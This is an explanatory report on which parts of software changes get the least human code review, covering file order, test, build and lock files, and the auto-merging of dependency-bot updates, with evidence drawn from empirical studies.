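# Where software review is thin, and how coding agents change that

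## What does code review check, and how can anyone tell how closely a change was read?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a piece of software before it becomes part of the program. The practice began as formal inspection, a method set out in 1976 by Michael Fagan of IBM, in which a group went through code line by line in long meetings. These inspections took up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). Review today is lighter. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, define it as informal, regular and based on software tools. Almost every team at Microsoft requires a review before code goes in, according to *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (2019).

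Requiring a review does not determine how much of the change anyone reads. A reviewer can study one file for half an hour, scroll past the next, and cover both with a single approval. This problem existed before AI, but it matters more now that coding agents, which are AI systems that edit code and propose changes with little step-by-step direction, can work so fast. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 400,000 changes that OpenAI's Codex alone proposed on the code-hosting site GitHub within two months of its release.

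### From pull request to merge

On GitHub, a pull request is a proposed set of changes to a project's code that stays open for comment until someone merges or closes it. GitHub's *Pull requests* explains that the reviewer gets a page with the discussion so far, the results of automated checks, and a "diff" showing the lines added and removed.

In an invented example, a small team runs a web service that shows ferry times. The service sometimes breaks because the ferry company's server fails to answer, so one developer opens a pull request that makes the service pause and try again. The pull request changes 407 lines across five files.

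The source file (40 lines) contains the new behaviour, and a colleague will normally read it. The test file (60 lines) runs that code against a fake server that fails twice, and checks that the third attempt succeeds. The test runs as part of continuous integration (CI), the automated building and testing of each change. It can pass even if it checks too little, so somebody has to read the test too.

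To handle the pauses, the developer has brought in a small library as a dependency, meaning outside code that a project uses. She adds one line to the manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies and the versions it accepts. Copes's *The package-lock.json guide* gives the example "fastify": "^5.6.0", where the caret means that later versions are also accepted, up to the next major release. The lockfile then grows by 300 lines. This file records the exact version of every dependency, including the transitive ones, which other dependencies bring in. npm, the usual tool for installing JavaScript packages, generates the file automatically, and npm's *package-lock.json* recommends storing it with the project so that colleagues and CI install exactly the same packages. The reviewer can read the manifest line at a glance, but the 300 lockfile lines name some twenty packages whose own code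 does not appear in the pull request.

The last file is the CI configuration (6 lines), which lists the steps CI runs. The developer changed it so the tests also run on a newer version of the language. CI will fail if the file is malformed. But if a mistake in the file leaves out some tests, the rest still pass and the page shows no problem, so catching the mistake depends on a reader who knows what the file should contain.

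When the pull request opens, CI starts and a colleague receives a notification. According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, the colleague can comment, approve or request changes. A project can choose to require a certain number of approvals, passing CI checks, or the consent of a "code owner", the person responsible for particular files, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. By default, these rules don't apply to the project's administrators. A project can also turn on auto-merge, which merges a pull request without a further human decision once it meets the set conditions.

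The author of a change may be a program. If the ferry project only needed a newer version of its library, a dependency bot such as Dependabot or Renovate might open the pull request. These bots follow fixed rules and do little besides update version numbers. A coding agent could have produced all five files from a one-sentence request. An AI reviewer may also comment on the change, or even approve it.

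### What review is for

Bacchelli and Bird studied why people at Microsoft review code. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects ranked first, with 44% of the programmers calling it their main reason. Code improvement (readability, consistency, removing dead code) followed closely. Respondents also valued review for spreading knowledge of the code around the team. Managers also cited transparency, meaning that nobody should be able to change the program in secret, a motive researchers had largely overlooked.

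Only 14% of the 570 comments, however, concerned defects, compared with 29% for code improvements, and most of the defect comments dealt with minor logic errors. Five comments concerned security. Bacchelli and Bird attribute the gap to how well reviewers understand the change. Finding defects requires more knowledge of the change than any other review goal in their survey, and 91% of the programmers said they take longer to review unfamiliar files.

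*The End of Code Review* builds on this finding to argue that agents should take over from human inspectors. It also draws on a later Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews there "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical sort. That is a fair reading of the comments, but comments don't record everything that review prevents. One manager in the 2013 study thought that having to explain code to peers raises the standard of coding, and errors that authors fix because they expect a review never appear in the comments. Agarwal and colleagues also note that studies of project histories have linked participation in review to the later quality of the software.

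Review serves different purposes for different files, so the effect of skimming depends on the file. If nobody reads the ferry project's source file closely, the team loses a chance to catch a bug and to have a second person understand the retry code. Nobody needs to know the lockfile by heart, but reviewing it can give the team control over which outside code gets in.

### Measuring scrutiny

In this report, a low-scrutiny zone is a kind of file, change or author that measurably gets less human checking than others in the same project. This definition depends on how checking is measured, and every available measure can be wrong.

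The simplest measure is review coverage, the share of changes with a recorded review. It doesn't capture how much a reviewer read without commenting. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, a review submitted through the API must include text if it comments or requests changes, but not if it approves. For *Code Review as Decision-Making* (Gullstrand Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält, 2025), one of the researchers sat beside ten developers at a software company during 34 real reviews. Thirteen ended in a favourable vote and no comment. Counting comments would not distinguish between these thirteen, although seven took five minutes or less and one took 21 minutes.

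In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used AIDev, a public dataset of agent-written pull requests on GitHub with human-written ones for comparison. They counted every pull request without comments as not reviewed, because the data could not distinguish a silent approval from no reading at all. But they counted a comment that said only "lgtm" ("looks good to me") as human review.

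Machine comments further distort measures of review coverage. Among 5,574 human-written pull requests in the same data, about 65% had received some kind of review, but only 31% had received one in which a person took part, so counting every review as human would roughly double the apparent human coverage. Machines wrote 56% of the comments.

A stricter measure counts only review by someone other than the author. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects by who had taken part in the review. In the average project, 30.5% of the human-written pull requests showed no human review, and in a further 21.5% the only person in the discussion was the author. Coverage is therefore about 70% if the author's own remarks count and 48% if they do not. When the researchers pooled all the pull requests instead of giving each project equal weight, the share of human-written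 changes without review fell to about 14%, presumably because the busiest projects review more. When an agent writes the code, the person who gave it the task can be counted as either the author or an independent reviewer, and the study's comparison between agents and people reverses depending on that choice.

The number of comments on a change gives some sense of how closely it was read. Researchers usually divide it by the size of the change, since four comments on ten lines mean more than four on a thousand. Suppose the ferry pull request gets four comments. That is about 10 per thousand lines if all 407 lines count, but 37 if the 300 lines that npm wrote are left out. Agarwal and colleagues class anything above 20 per thousand as heavily discussed, so whether this review qualifies could depend on whether one file is counted. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern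 Resolution* (2026) points out that even a useful comment may lead to an incomplete fix, or to one that someone later reverses. Some comments are even a sign of shallow reading. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird about reviewers who had commented on formatting and missed security problems in the same code.

Time to merge is easy to collect, but it is a poor estimate of how long anyone spent reading. If the ferry pull request opens at four on Monday afternoon, the colleague might get to it at eleven the next morning, read for fifteen minutes, ask for a change, and approve the new version at three. That takes 23 hours, including perhaps twenty minutes of reading. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a median time from submission to acceptance of under four hours at Google and under 24 hours in eight large open-source projects, while the reviews they watched lasted 19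 minutes on average. These are different organisations, so the ratio is rough, but most of the interval is plainly waiting. Time to merge is more useful as an upper limit on reading time. If a change merges two minutes after the pull request opens, nobody spent half an hour reading it there, although a colleague may have looked at it beforehand.

Experiments can measure reading more directly than these traces, which reviewers leave in passing. In the most common design, researchers plant known defects in a change and count how many reviewers find them. The result depends on the defect. In a 2022 talk for Never Work in Theory, a website about research on software development, Bacchelli described an experiment in which two groups saw the same files in opposite orders. Both groups were equally likely to find a missing statement that anyone could spot without much thought. But the order made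 a large difference to whether they found an error at the edge of a permitted range, which required comparing the code with its documentation. If the researchers had planted only the easy bug, they would have concluded that reviewers read each file with equal care, wherever it appeared.

Eye tracking records where people look, not which defects they find. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used it on 32 practitioners to measure how long their eyes rested on a passage and how far they jumped between rests, since long jumps are a sign of skimming. People had written all the code, but when a label attributed it to an AI system, participants' eyes rested on it longer and their jumps were no shorter. So even in a laboratory, reviewers can spend more time on code without reading it more thoroughly. The study also gave them easy material, single Python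 files of about 77 lines each, with nothing like a lockfile.

Comparing files or authors within one project removes some of these errors, since the same habits and tools apply to both sides, but it doesn't remove errors that affect one side more than the other. If reviewers tend to approve small changes without commenting, for example, small changes will look neglected whether or not anyone read them. The evidence that part of a project gets little scrutiny is therefore strongest when measures with different faults agree, such as low comment counts and missed defects in an experiment.

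### Thin review is not always dangerous review

Reviewers have limited time and would waste much of it by reading every change with equal care. The value of a careful reading depends on how likely the change is to contain a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, and how likely something else is to catch it first. Skimming is reasonable if any of these makes the expected loss small. The few Microsoft teams in *Code Reviewing in the Trenches* that waive review mostly do so for trivial changes. One architect whom Gullstrand Heander and colleagues observed assumed that a change would include tests because it came from the former owner of the team's test framework. Several of the practitioners whose writing Agarwal and colleagues collected want to make such distinctions a policy, with human sign-off for material changes and automated checks for routine ones.

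The reasoning is sound if its estimates are accurate, and those usually come from experience with honest mistakes. In the ferry project, a badly worded log message does little harm, and a broken retry loop will probably fail its test. A lockfile rarely contains an accidental error, and when it does, the installation or the tests will often fail. But CI can only show that the software still behaves as the tests require. If one of the twenty new packages does its job and also does something harmful, every check can pass, and the team's good record with lockfiles is very weak evidence of how likely that is.

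## Which files in a change do human reviewers examine least?

GitHub and Gerrit, another widely used review tool, list the files in a change alphabetically. Bacchelli (2022) cites an earlier study in which more than half of the reviews began with the first file shown, and almost 40% of the moves between files went to the next one in the list. If reviewers tire or run out of time before the end of the list, the last files will get the least care, whatever they contain.

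### Position in the list

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether files listed later in a change receive less review. The first of their two tests used 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects on GitHub, of which only about 12% had received a review comment from a person. In pull requests of up to ten files, files further down the list received fewer comments. The correlation was weak, at −0.20 (0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfectly steady decline), but it remained after the researchers controlled for the number of lines changed, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

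Derek Jones fitted his own model to the same data in The Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*, using pull requests with fewer than ten files and at least one comment. Each file received about 16% fewer comments than the one before it, so the third file received about 71% as many as the first (0.84 × 0.84), and the sixth about 42%. Jones calls the model a rough guide. It explains 36% of the variation and doesn't account for what the files contain, so some of the decline may come from the kinds of file that come late in the sort order.

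The pattern also appears in commercial software. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2023) analysed 9,475 code reviews from IntelliJ IDEA, a programming tool made by JetBrains, chosen from 51,566 because they suited the question. The changes under review averaged about 15 files, of which fewer than two received a comment. The correlation between a file's position and the comments it received was −0.12, weaker than in the Java projects.

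Fewer comments on a file don't necessarily mean that reviewers read it less, because a reviewer may point out a repeated problem once, near the top, and expect the author to fix it everywhere. Fregnan and colleagues checked 100 pull requests by hand and found such comments in eight, which is too few to explain the whole pattern. They then ran the experiment that Bacchelli described in his talk.

In the experiment, 106 participants reviewed an invented change of five short Java files, with one defect in the first file and another in the last. The researchers randomly chose which defective file each participant saw first. One defect was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although the documentation specified 10% off for levels 2 to 4. The other was a missing "break" statement, which made the program charge British customers the wrong shipping cost.

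| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues describe the first row as 64% lower odds of finding the defect. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. With the discount rule first, 34 people found the defect and 22 missed it, so the odds were 1.55. With the rule last, 18 found it and 32 missed it, so the odds were 0.56, which is 64% lower. The probability falls by less. For example, a reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a defect has odds of 1. Cutting those odds by 64% leaves 0.36, which is a probability of 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26%.

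Odds and probability are easy to confuse. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites the experiment as showing that bugs in the first file were 64% more likely to be found. This treats odds as probability and leaves out the second defect. The experiment's estimate is also imprecise because the groups were small. A standard 95% interval calculated from the counts in the table runs from 20% to 83% lower odds.

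For the missing break, the difference between first and last place was not statistically significant, but this does not show that position made no difference. The odds of finding the defect were 31% lower in last place, with an interval from 68% lower to 49% higher. That range includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one for the discount rule. When Jones analysed both defects together, which of the two a participant was looking for made no significant difference.

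Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the discount error took more effort to find than the missing break, a familiar pattern that one participant reported looking for in every such piece of code. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it because it included only one defect of each kind.

Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1. Most of them, 77 of the 106, denied that file position had influenced whether they found the discount error. Jones found that seeing a defect first helped about as much as three more years of Java experience, but his model explained almost none of the variation in who found which defects.

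Time on screen is only a rough guide to attention. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes an eye-tracking study of 207 people in which novices spent longer than experts looking at code they were trying to understand. Eye tracking could show how reading changes over a long list of files, but recent studies have covered other topics. Khojah and colleagues used single files, and in *An Eye for Trust* (2026), 37 participants worked on fixing bugs with help from either a colleague or GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

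It is less clear whether a file's position affects the bugs that reach users. Rahman and colleagues examined 330,343 pull requests of two or more files from 182 projects. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug-fixing commit to that file, identified by words such as "fix" or "error" in the commit message. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% of those in thirtieth. The correlation was only 0.02. But more than half of all files had bugs by this measure, so it surely includes a lot of ordinary maintenance, which would make any real effect harder to detect.

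*Not One to Rule Them All* (Rahman et al., 2025) reports that 44.6% of the reviewers studied didn't follow the alphabetical order in which files were listed. They often started with the largest edits or with files connected to the description of the change.

### The size of the change

A file also gets less discussion when it is part of a larger change. In Rahman and colleagues' data, each additional file in a change lowered a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a 15-file change has about 60% lower odds of a comment than one in a five-file change. If comments are rare, doubling a change from five files to ten would increase the number of files that get a comment by only about a quarter.

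This could be fatigue, but large changes also tend to include repetitive edits, such as renaming something that appears in dozens of places, which give reviewers little to discuss. The model behind the 8.7% figure doesn't account for this, because its only other variable is whether the file later needed a bug fix. Fregnan and colleagues found that files with more added lines get more comments, so the thinner discussion in large changes is linked to the number of files rather than the length of the edit to each one.

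Rahman and colleagues found hidden bugs, by their measure, in more than 60% of files in changes of two or three files, 35% in changes of exactly ten, and more than 59% in changes of over twenty. They suggest that a very small change gives reviewers too little context and a very large one too much to keep in mind. Another possible reason is that small changes often go to files already under repair, which will soon need another fix however well anyone reviews them. The researchers advise against treating ten files as a target.

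### Test files

Tests attract fewer comments partly because they often come late in an alphabetical list. But even in Fregnan and colleagues' model, which controls for position, test files had roughly half the odds of receiving any comment. Jones also found about 50% fewer comments on tests.

Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018), in *When Testing Meets Code Review*, compared how often reviewers commented on test files and on production files, which hold the code that users run. They used reviews from three large open-source projects, Eclipse, OpenStack and Qt, and included only reviews with at least one comment. When a change contained both kinds of file, 43% of the production files and 29% of the test files received a comment. When a change contained only one kind, the figures were 44% for production files and 48% for test files.

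Reviewers are evidently willing to discuss tests, but they discuss them less than production code when the same reviewer has to cover both. However, changes that contain only tests may differ in other ways. For example, someone who submits only tests probably wants comments on them.

The researchers also checked whether tests are less likely to contain mistakes, which would justify giving them less attention. Of the nine characteristics they used to predict later defects in a file, whether it was a test mattered least and how much it had recently changed mattered most.

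The gap is smaller on GitHub but still there. In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on six large projects. In changes that included both production and test files, 35.9% of the production files and 26.7% of the test files received comments. When the two kinds of file were changed separately, the rates were again almost equal. The projects differed widely. TensorFlow's reviewers treated both kinds of file about equally, whereas in the code editor VSCode, tests had received only 236 of 24,796 review comments over the project's whole history, less than 1%.

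Sun and colleagues also tested whether reviewers paid less attention to tests once a project adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. They found no significant shift across all six projects. After they excluded VSCode as an outlier, the odds ratio in favour of production files rose by about 39% immediately after adoption. In their abstract, they call this a "sharp pivot", which is too strong for a result that depends on leaving out one of the six projects. Such a shift is still plausible, because reviewers may assume that a passing test has already been checked.

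*Test-Driven Code Review* (Spadini, Palomba and colleagues, 2019) gives firmer evidence on why people miss problems in tests. In its experiment, 92 developers completed 154 reviews of changes that contained deliberate bugs and maintainability problems. Some reviews showed the tests first and others showed the production code first, but reviewers could switch between them at will. A further group saw only production code. Reviewers who saw the tests first found more of the bugs in the tests and the same proportion of bugs in production code, but fewer of the maintainability problems in production code.

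The researchers assigned the order at random, so the difference must be due to the order itself or chance. This suggests that tests get less scrutiny partly because reviewers usually reach them second. Spadini, Aniche and colleagues interviewed 12 developers, of whom seven preferred to start with production code and three with tests. Putting tests first also had a drawback, so it seems to have shifted some of the reviewers' attention without adding to the total.

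Bacchelli, who worked on both experiments, thought showing tests first might only offset a prejudice against them. If so, order would not matter between two production files. That doubt led to the five-file experiment, where the results for the discount rule showed that order can matter between production files.

### Build files

Build files specify how to turn source code into a working program, including which outside libraries to use. *Code Review of Build System Specifications* (Nejati, Alfadel and McIntosh, 2023) studied 502,931 changes in Qt and Eclipse. When build files and production files changed together, 7.2% of the build files received a comment, compared with 14.2% of the production files.

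Test files received comments about as often as production files when the two were reviewed separately, but build files did not. When a change contained only build files, 5.9% of them received a comment, and the odds were about twice as high for production files reviewed on their own. Competition for the reviewer's time therefore can't be the main reason build files receive fewer comments.

Interviews by Nejati and colleagues suggest that few people are able or willing to review build files. Eight of the nine developers interviewed considered this review critical. Eight also mentioned a lack of interest in build systems or knowledge of them, and interviewees said that a small group of specialists did most of the work. *Does Impact Analysis Support the Review of Changes to Build Specifications?* (2026) also describes scarce expertise and limited tools, and adds that a change to a build file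 can have effects well beyond the files a reviewer sees.

Many edits to build files are routine, such as adding a file name to a list, and may need few comments. But when Nejati and colleagues sorted 500 review comments on build files, they found that 29.6% pointed out a defect, about twice the share that Bacchelli and Bird had found in review comments at Microsoft. Either build files contain more mistakes that a reader can spot, or reviewers comment on them only when something is wrong. The comments alone don't show which is true, but reviewing these files does turn up real faults. Projects rarely test their build files systematically, so review is often the only check.

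The Eclipse build files in the study are also manifests, because Eclipse projects use Maven, a build tool that keeps build instructions and the list of dependencies in the same file. Some of this evidence is therefore about the files where projects choose their outside code. However, only 16 of the 500 comments were about configuring libraries and plugins, and another 16 were about versions of outside components. The study did not cover CI configuration or lockfiles.

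For such files, position and type can have opposite effects on how much attention reviewers give. If the ferry project uses the usual file names, an alphabetical list puts the CI configuration first, then the lockfile and the manifest, then the source file, and the test last. If only position mattered, reviewers would examine the CI file most carefully and the test least. Fregnan and colleagues' main model can't show whether an early position makes up for a file type that reviewers tend to neglect, because it includes only Java files.

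### Files with a record of defects

In the Qt project, previously defective files got less rigorous review than clean files, and so did files that later turned out to have defects. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2015) reported this in *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files*, which examined 11,736 reviews of changes to 24,486 files.

The findings don't establish that thin review let the defects in, because the researchers observed past reviews, and the files differed in more than how closely people had reviewed them. Suppose only one developer really understands a complicated old file. Her colleagues approve her changes quickly because they have little to say, and she makes more mistakes than usual because the code is difficult. Thin review and defects would then occur together even if a longer look by the same colleagues would have caught nothing. A rushed release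 could produce the same pattern.

Separating these explanations would require randomly assigning similar changes to lighter or heavier review, then counting the defects that got through. Thongtanunam and colleagues write only that rigour "shares a link" with defects. They also found that reviewers of both kinds of file mostly raised concerns about future maintenance and seldom about faulty logic, so it is unclear how many defects more review of the same sort would have prevented.

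Rahman and colleagues found the opposite in a larger dataset. Files that later needed a bug fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment, after controlling for the size of the change. Difficult code probably attracts both comments and bugs, so this correlation doesn't show that comments cause bugs. The Qt correlation doesn't establish cause either, even though it fits what most people already believe about review.

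### Which effects have experimental support

The evidence is strongest for files that appear late in a change and for test files. In experiments on each, researchers planted defects and randomized the file order, and reviewers missed more defects in the files that came later. Comment counts from real projects show the same pattern. But the experiments used small Java changes, and the effect of position is statistically clear for only one defect. Neither experiment measured the effect in a change of 15 files, the average in the IntelliJ IDEA study.

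The figures for build files and for the number of files in a change only count comments. They show the size of the gap in comments between build files and ordinary code, but not how many more mistakes reviewers miss in build files, because none of these experiments planted a defect in one.

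## How much human checking do Dependabot updates get before they are merged?

Many changes to manifests and lockfiles come from dependency bots. In one 30-day period, Dependabot opened about 403,000 pull requests on GitHub and Renovate about 120,000, according to Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub*. These pull requests show the new version number but not the third-party code that the update brings in.

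### How an update reaches a project

Suppose the ferry project's developers want to keep its retry library current. They add a configuration file that tells Dependabot where to find the manifest and whether to check for new versions daily, weekly or monthly. At each check, Dependabot compares the version in use with the latest release, by default ignoring releases less than three days old. If it finds a newer version, it opens a pull request that updates the version number and includes any release notes it can find. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* recommends that a developer then check that the tests pass, review the changelog and release notes, and merge, but does not include reading the library's new code among these steps.

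Dependabot also opens security updates in response to alerts that a version in use has a known vulnerability. According to GitHub's *Dependabot security updates*, these propose the lowest version that contains the fix, whereas version updates propose the latest. Security updates don't follow the project's schedule.

Projects often use the version number to decide which updates a person should check. Under a common convention called semantic versioning, the three parts of a number such as 5.6.0 are the major, minor and patch versions. Only a change in the major version should break code that uses the package.

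Dependabot has no built-in auto-merge setting. Its earlier version, Dependabot Preview, had one, but GitHub's *Goodbye Dependabot Preview, hello Dependabot* (2021) ruled it out for Dependabot, saying "We always recommend verifying your dependencies before merging them". Projects can still add auto-merge themselves, and GitHub's *Automate Dependabot with Actions* shows how. When a pull request opens, a short program runs in CI, confirms that Dependabot is the author, and checks whether the update is major, minor or patch. It then turns on auto-merge if the update fits the project's rule, which in GitHub's example allows only patch updates to one named package. Auto-merge waits for tests to pass only if the project requires it. Another example on the same page automatically approves every Dependabot pull request.

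Renovate has auto-merge built in. It waits for passing tests by default, and assigns reviewers to an update set to auto-merge only if the tests fail. In one mode, it doesn't open a pull request for an update that passes, so the update appears only as a new commit in the project's history. Renovate's documentation recommends auto-merge wherever the developer would have clicked "merge" anyway, and notes that many users turn it on for all minor and patch updates.

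A software team at the University of Cambridge merges Renovate's updates automatically by default. The team requires someone other than the author to approve each change, and the University of Cambridge's *Auto-merging renovatebot Merge Requests* explains that a second bot approves Renovate's updates. Since August 2026 the default has covered minor as well as patch updates, according to the University of Cambridge's *How to enable automerge with renovatebot*, which tells developers to choose a level based on their confidence in their CI. The second bot approves updates only on working days, so that somebody is more likely to be around to undo a bad one. Like machine comments, these approvals can inflate measures of review coverage.

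### How quickly projects merge updates

Much of what researchers know about how projects handle Dependabot pull requests comes from *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022). The paper covers those opened by mid-February 2022 in 1,823 active GitHub projects, half of which had received more than 200 each. The projects merged 70.13% of the 502,752 regular version updates, with a median time to merge of 0.18 days, or a little over four hours.

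The merge rate is probably higher than is typical for Dependabot, because the study included only projects that had already merged at least ten of its pull requests. Dependabot itself, rather than a reviewer, seems to have closed most of the 30% that were not merged. The researchers examined ten closed pull requests and found that Dependabot had closed nine of them, because a newer version had come out or somebody had updated the package by hand.

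People took some visible action on about 72% of the regular updates. This is a much looser measure than review coverage, since it counts any visible action, such as adding a label. The median time to the first human action was 0.17 days, almost the same as the median time to merge, so in many cases the first visible action was probably the merge itself.

He and colleagues also report that auto-merge tools from outside Dependabot, such as CI programs and GitHub apps, merged 8.17% of the pull requests. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a share of all Dependabot pull requests. If so, it is about 12% of those merged. For the rest, the data don't show whether a developer read the release notes or merged just because the automated checks passed. The 8.17% figure may understate how many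 projects wanted auto-merge, because some of these tools stopped working after GitHub restricted the CI programs that Dependabot's pull requests can start.

Security updates made up 6.9% of the Dependabot pull requests. Projects merged about 75% of them, slightly more than of regular updates, but took longer to merge them. He et al. call the difference in time large, but it depended on whether the project had set up version updates. In projects that had, the median time to merge was 0.18 days for both kinds. The mean was 3.45 days for security updates and 1.76 for regular ones, so a minority of slow cases accounts for the difference in means. In projects that had not set up version updates at the time, the median security update took 0.76 days, or about 18 hours.

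The slower merges are surprising because 73% of the 131 developers the researchers surveyed said they gave security updates higher priority. The delay may be because developers consider some of the vulnerabilities irrelevant. One respondent wanted Dependabot to ignore vulnerabilities in packages used only during development. Closer review doesn't seem to be the reason, since more than half of the respondents disagreed that security updates take more work to review.

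### Tests in place of review

About 85% of the surveyed developers agreed that they respond quickly to a Dependabot update if they can merge it safely. He et al. take "safely" to mean that the tests pass. When tests fail, these developers tend to leave the pull request alone and do the update by hand. "I almost never have to look at Dependabot PRs because I have tests", one of them wrote. Others use Dependabot only as a reminder and do every update themselves. This may be no more careful than relying on tests, since one developer who works this way described checking whether anything had broken, which tests also check.

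The respondents were only about a tenth of the people contacted, and most had handled hundreds of these pull requests, so occasional users may behave differently. The merge data fit their account, though. Dependabot can display a compatibility score, the percentage of CI runs that passed when other projects made the same update. Only 3.4% of the pull requests had a score. Of those, projects merged 80% of the updates with a perfect score and only 30% of those scoring below 80%. The score may have had little influence on these decisions, since an update that fails other projects' tests is likely to fail a project's own tests too.

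A passing test can miss changes in behavior that it doesn't check. Suppose Dependabot proposes a patch update to the ferry project's retry library, and the project's test checks that the library makes a third attempt after two failures. If the update makes the library wait much longer between attempts, the test won't reveal this to the developers unless it also checks the delay. They can't rely on the version number either, because studies of Java packages cited by Tanaka and colleagues found breaking changes in minor and patch releases too.

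A passing test is much weaker evidence that a release contains no malicious code than that it works, because malicious code can leave everything the test checks working. CI also has to install and run the new version to test it, so harmful code may already have run by the time the result appears.

The other material in the pull request adds little protection. Whoever publishes a release also writes its release notes, and 24.8% of the Dependabot pull requests in He and colleagues' data showed no release notes. GitHub can warn about a malicious package, but only after the package has been flagged as malicious in its database, according to GitHub's *Malware alerts*. Some developers know how little they check. One survey respondent, who described merging about 60 updates a day, couldn't tell whether hackers had published any of them and wished that an authority would inspect releases first.

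### What auto-merge saves

Leaving updates unmerged also has a downside, because a project's dependencies become outdated. In a study of 613 JavaScript projects, He and colleagues measured how outdated each project was. For each direct dependency, they calculated the time between the release of the version in use and the release of the newest version, then averaged these times across the project. A project with one current dependency and one that is 60 days behind would score 30 days. The mean score fell from 48.99 days when the projects adopted Dependabot to 25.38 days three months later, and the median fell from about 14 days to under four.

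Dependabot doesn't account for all of that drop. The mean had already fallen by about the same amount in the three months before adoption, from 73.68 days to 48.99. In a regression that allowed for this existing trend, the mean still fell suddenly by about 31 days at adoption, although some of that could come from developers tidying up their dependencies while they set up the bot.

The study compared projects before and after they adopted Dependabot, so it doesn't show what auto-merge adds. Half of the merged updates were already merged within about four hours, so auto-merge would save little time on those. It would help mainly with updates that sit for days or that nobody gets round to merging.

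*Securing Dependencies*, by Mohayeji, Agaronian and colleagues, covers 978 JavaScript projects, whose developers merged 57% of 4,195 security updates. The developers fixed most of the vulnerabilities behind the ignored updates by hand, but this took considerably longer, sometimes several months. Projects with tests and CI were more likely to merge the updates, perhaps because their developers worried less about breakage. These results favour merging security updates quickly, since each one fixes a known vulnerability. The results are less relevant to routine version updates, which usually don't fix one.

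Auto-merge also reduces notification fatigue, in which developers get so many automated messages that they start ignoring them. He and colleagues cite earlier research on Greenkeeper, a now-defunct dependency bot. Projects merged only 32% of its pull requests, and the researchers attributed this to notification fatigue and the suspicion that updates would break things. Dependabot's users were less unhappy, with 31% saying it often opened more pull requests than they could handle and 47% disagreeing. Still, 206 of the 1,823 projects had dropped it. Only 27 of them gave a reason; nine cited notification fatigue and three cited the lack of auto-merge. Most of the 206 kept automating their updates by other means, and 122 switched to Renovate.

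A project can reduce the number of notifications and still have a person decide what to merge. GitHub's *Tame Dependabot* describes GCToolkit, a Java library from Microsoft in which Dependabot updates accounted for 92 of 578 recorded changes by July 2026. Its developers switched from daily checks to monthly ones and grouped the updates, so they get one pull request a month for Java packages and one for CI components. Grouping was the feature that He and colleagues' respondents asked for most often. However, it doesn't guarantee that developers read more of the changes, since they can still accept ten new versions with one click because the tests pass.

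GitHub left auto-merge out of Dependabot because it thought developers should verify an update first. He and colleagues disagree, arguing that individual developers have neither the time nor the expertise to vet releases and that package registries such as npm should do it. They recommend offering auto-merge to projects with thorough tests.

The survey supports the point about developers. One respondent remarked that auto-merge only removes a click for someone who merges whenever the tests pass. But it also removes the hours before the click, when someone else might discover that a release is bad and a developer who never reads the code could hear about it before merging.

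### Measurements since 2022

The 8.17% figure dates from early 2022, and Tanaka and colleagues still used it in 2026. Two 2026 studies give newer merge rates for communities that maintain scientific software. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* covers Galaxy, and *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* covers nf-core.

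| Community | Author of the pull request | Merged | Median time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy | People | 88.7% | 7 hours |
| Galaxy | Dependabot | 68.6% | 8 hours |
| nf-core | People | 96.9% | 9 hours |
| nf-core | Dependabot | 72.1% | 13 hours |
| nf-core | Renovate | 98.5% | 10 hours |

Dependabot's merge rate is close to the 70% that He and colleagues found. Its updates weren't merged faster than human-written changes in either community, so these figures don't suggest that developers rush them. The figures also don't show that developers check them as carefully, because most of the time before a merge is usually spent waiting. The nf-core study suggests that Renovate's high merge rate reflects a good fit with the community's review process. But the rate would be just as high if Renovate had merged the updates itself, and the figures don't separate automatic merges from human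 ones.

GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* gives a more direct count for one unusual case, the malicious release of the JavaScript package axios in March 2026. It found 154 pull requests in which bots proposed the bad version. Projects merged 95 of them, and a bot did the merging in 50 of those. That is more than half, compared with roughly 12% in the 2022 data. But the bad version was available for only hours, which left most developers little time to merge it by hand, so bots probably merge a smaller share of ordinary updates.

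## What does a lockfile change leave unread?

A reviewer who skips the lockfile in a dependency update reads neither the list of packages the project will install nor the code in those packages. Even a close reading of the list would reveal almost nothing about the code.

### How one line becomes hundreds

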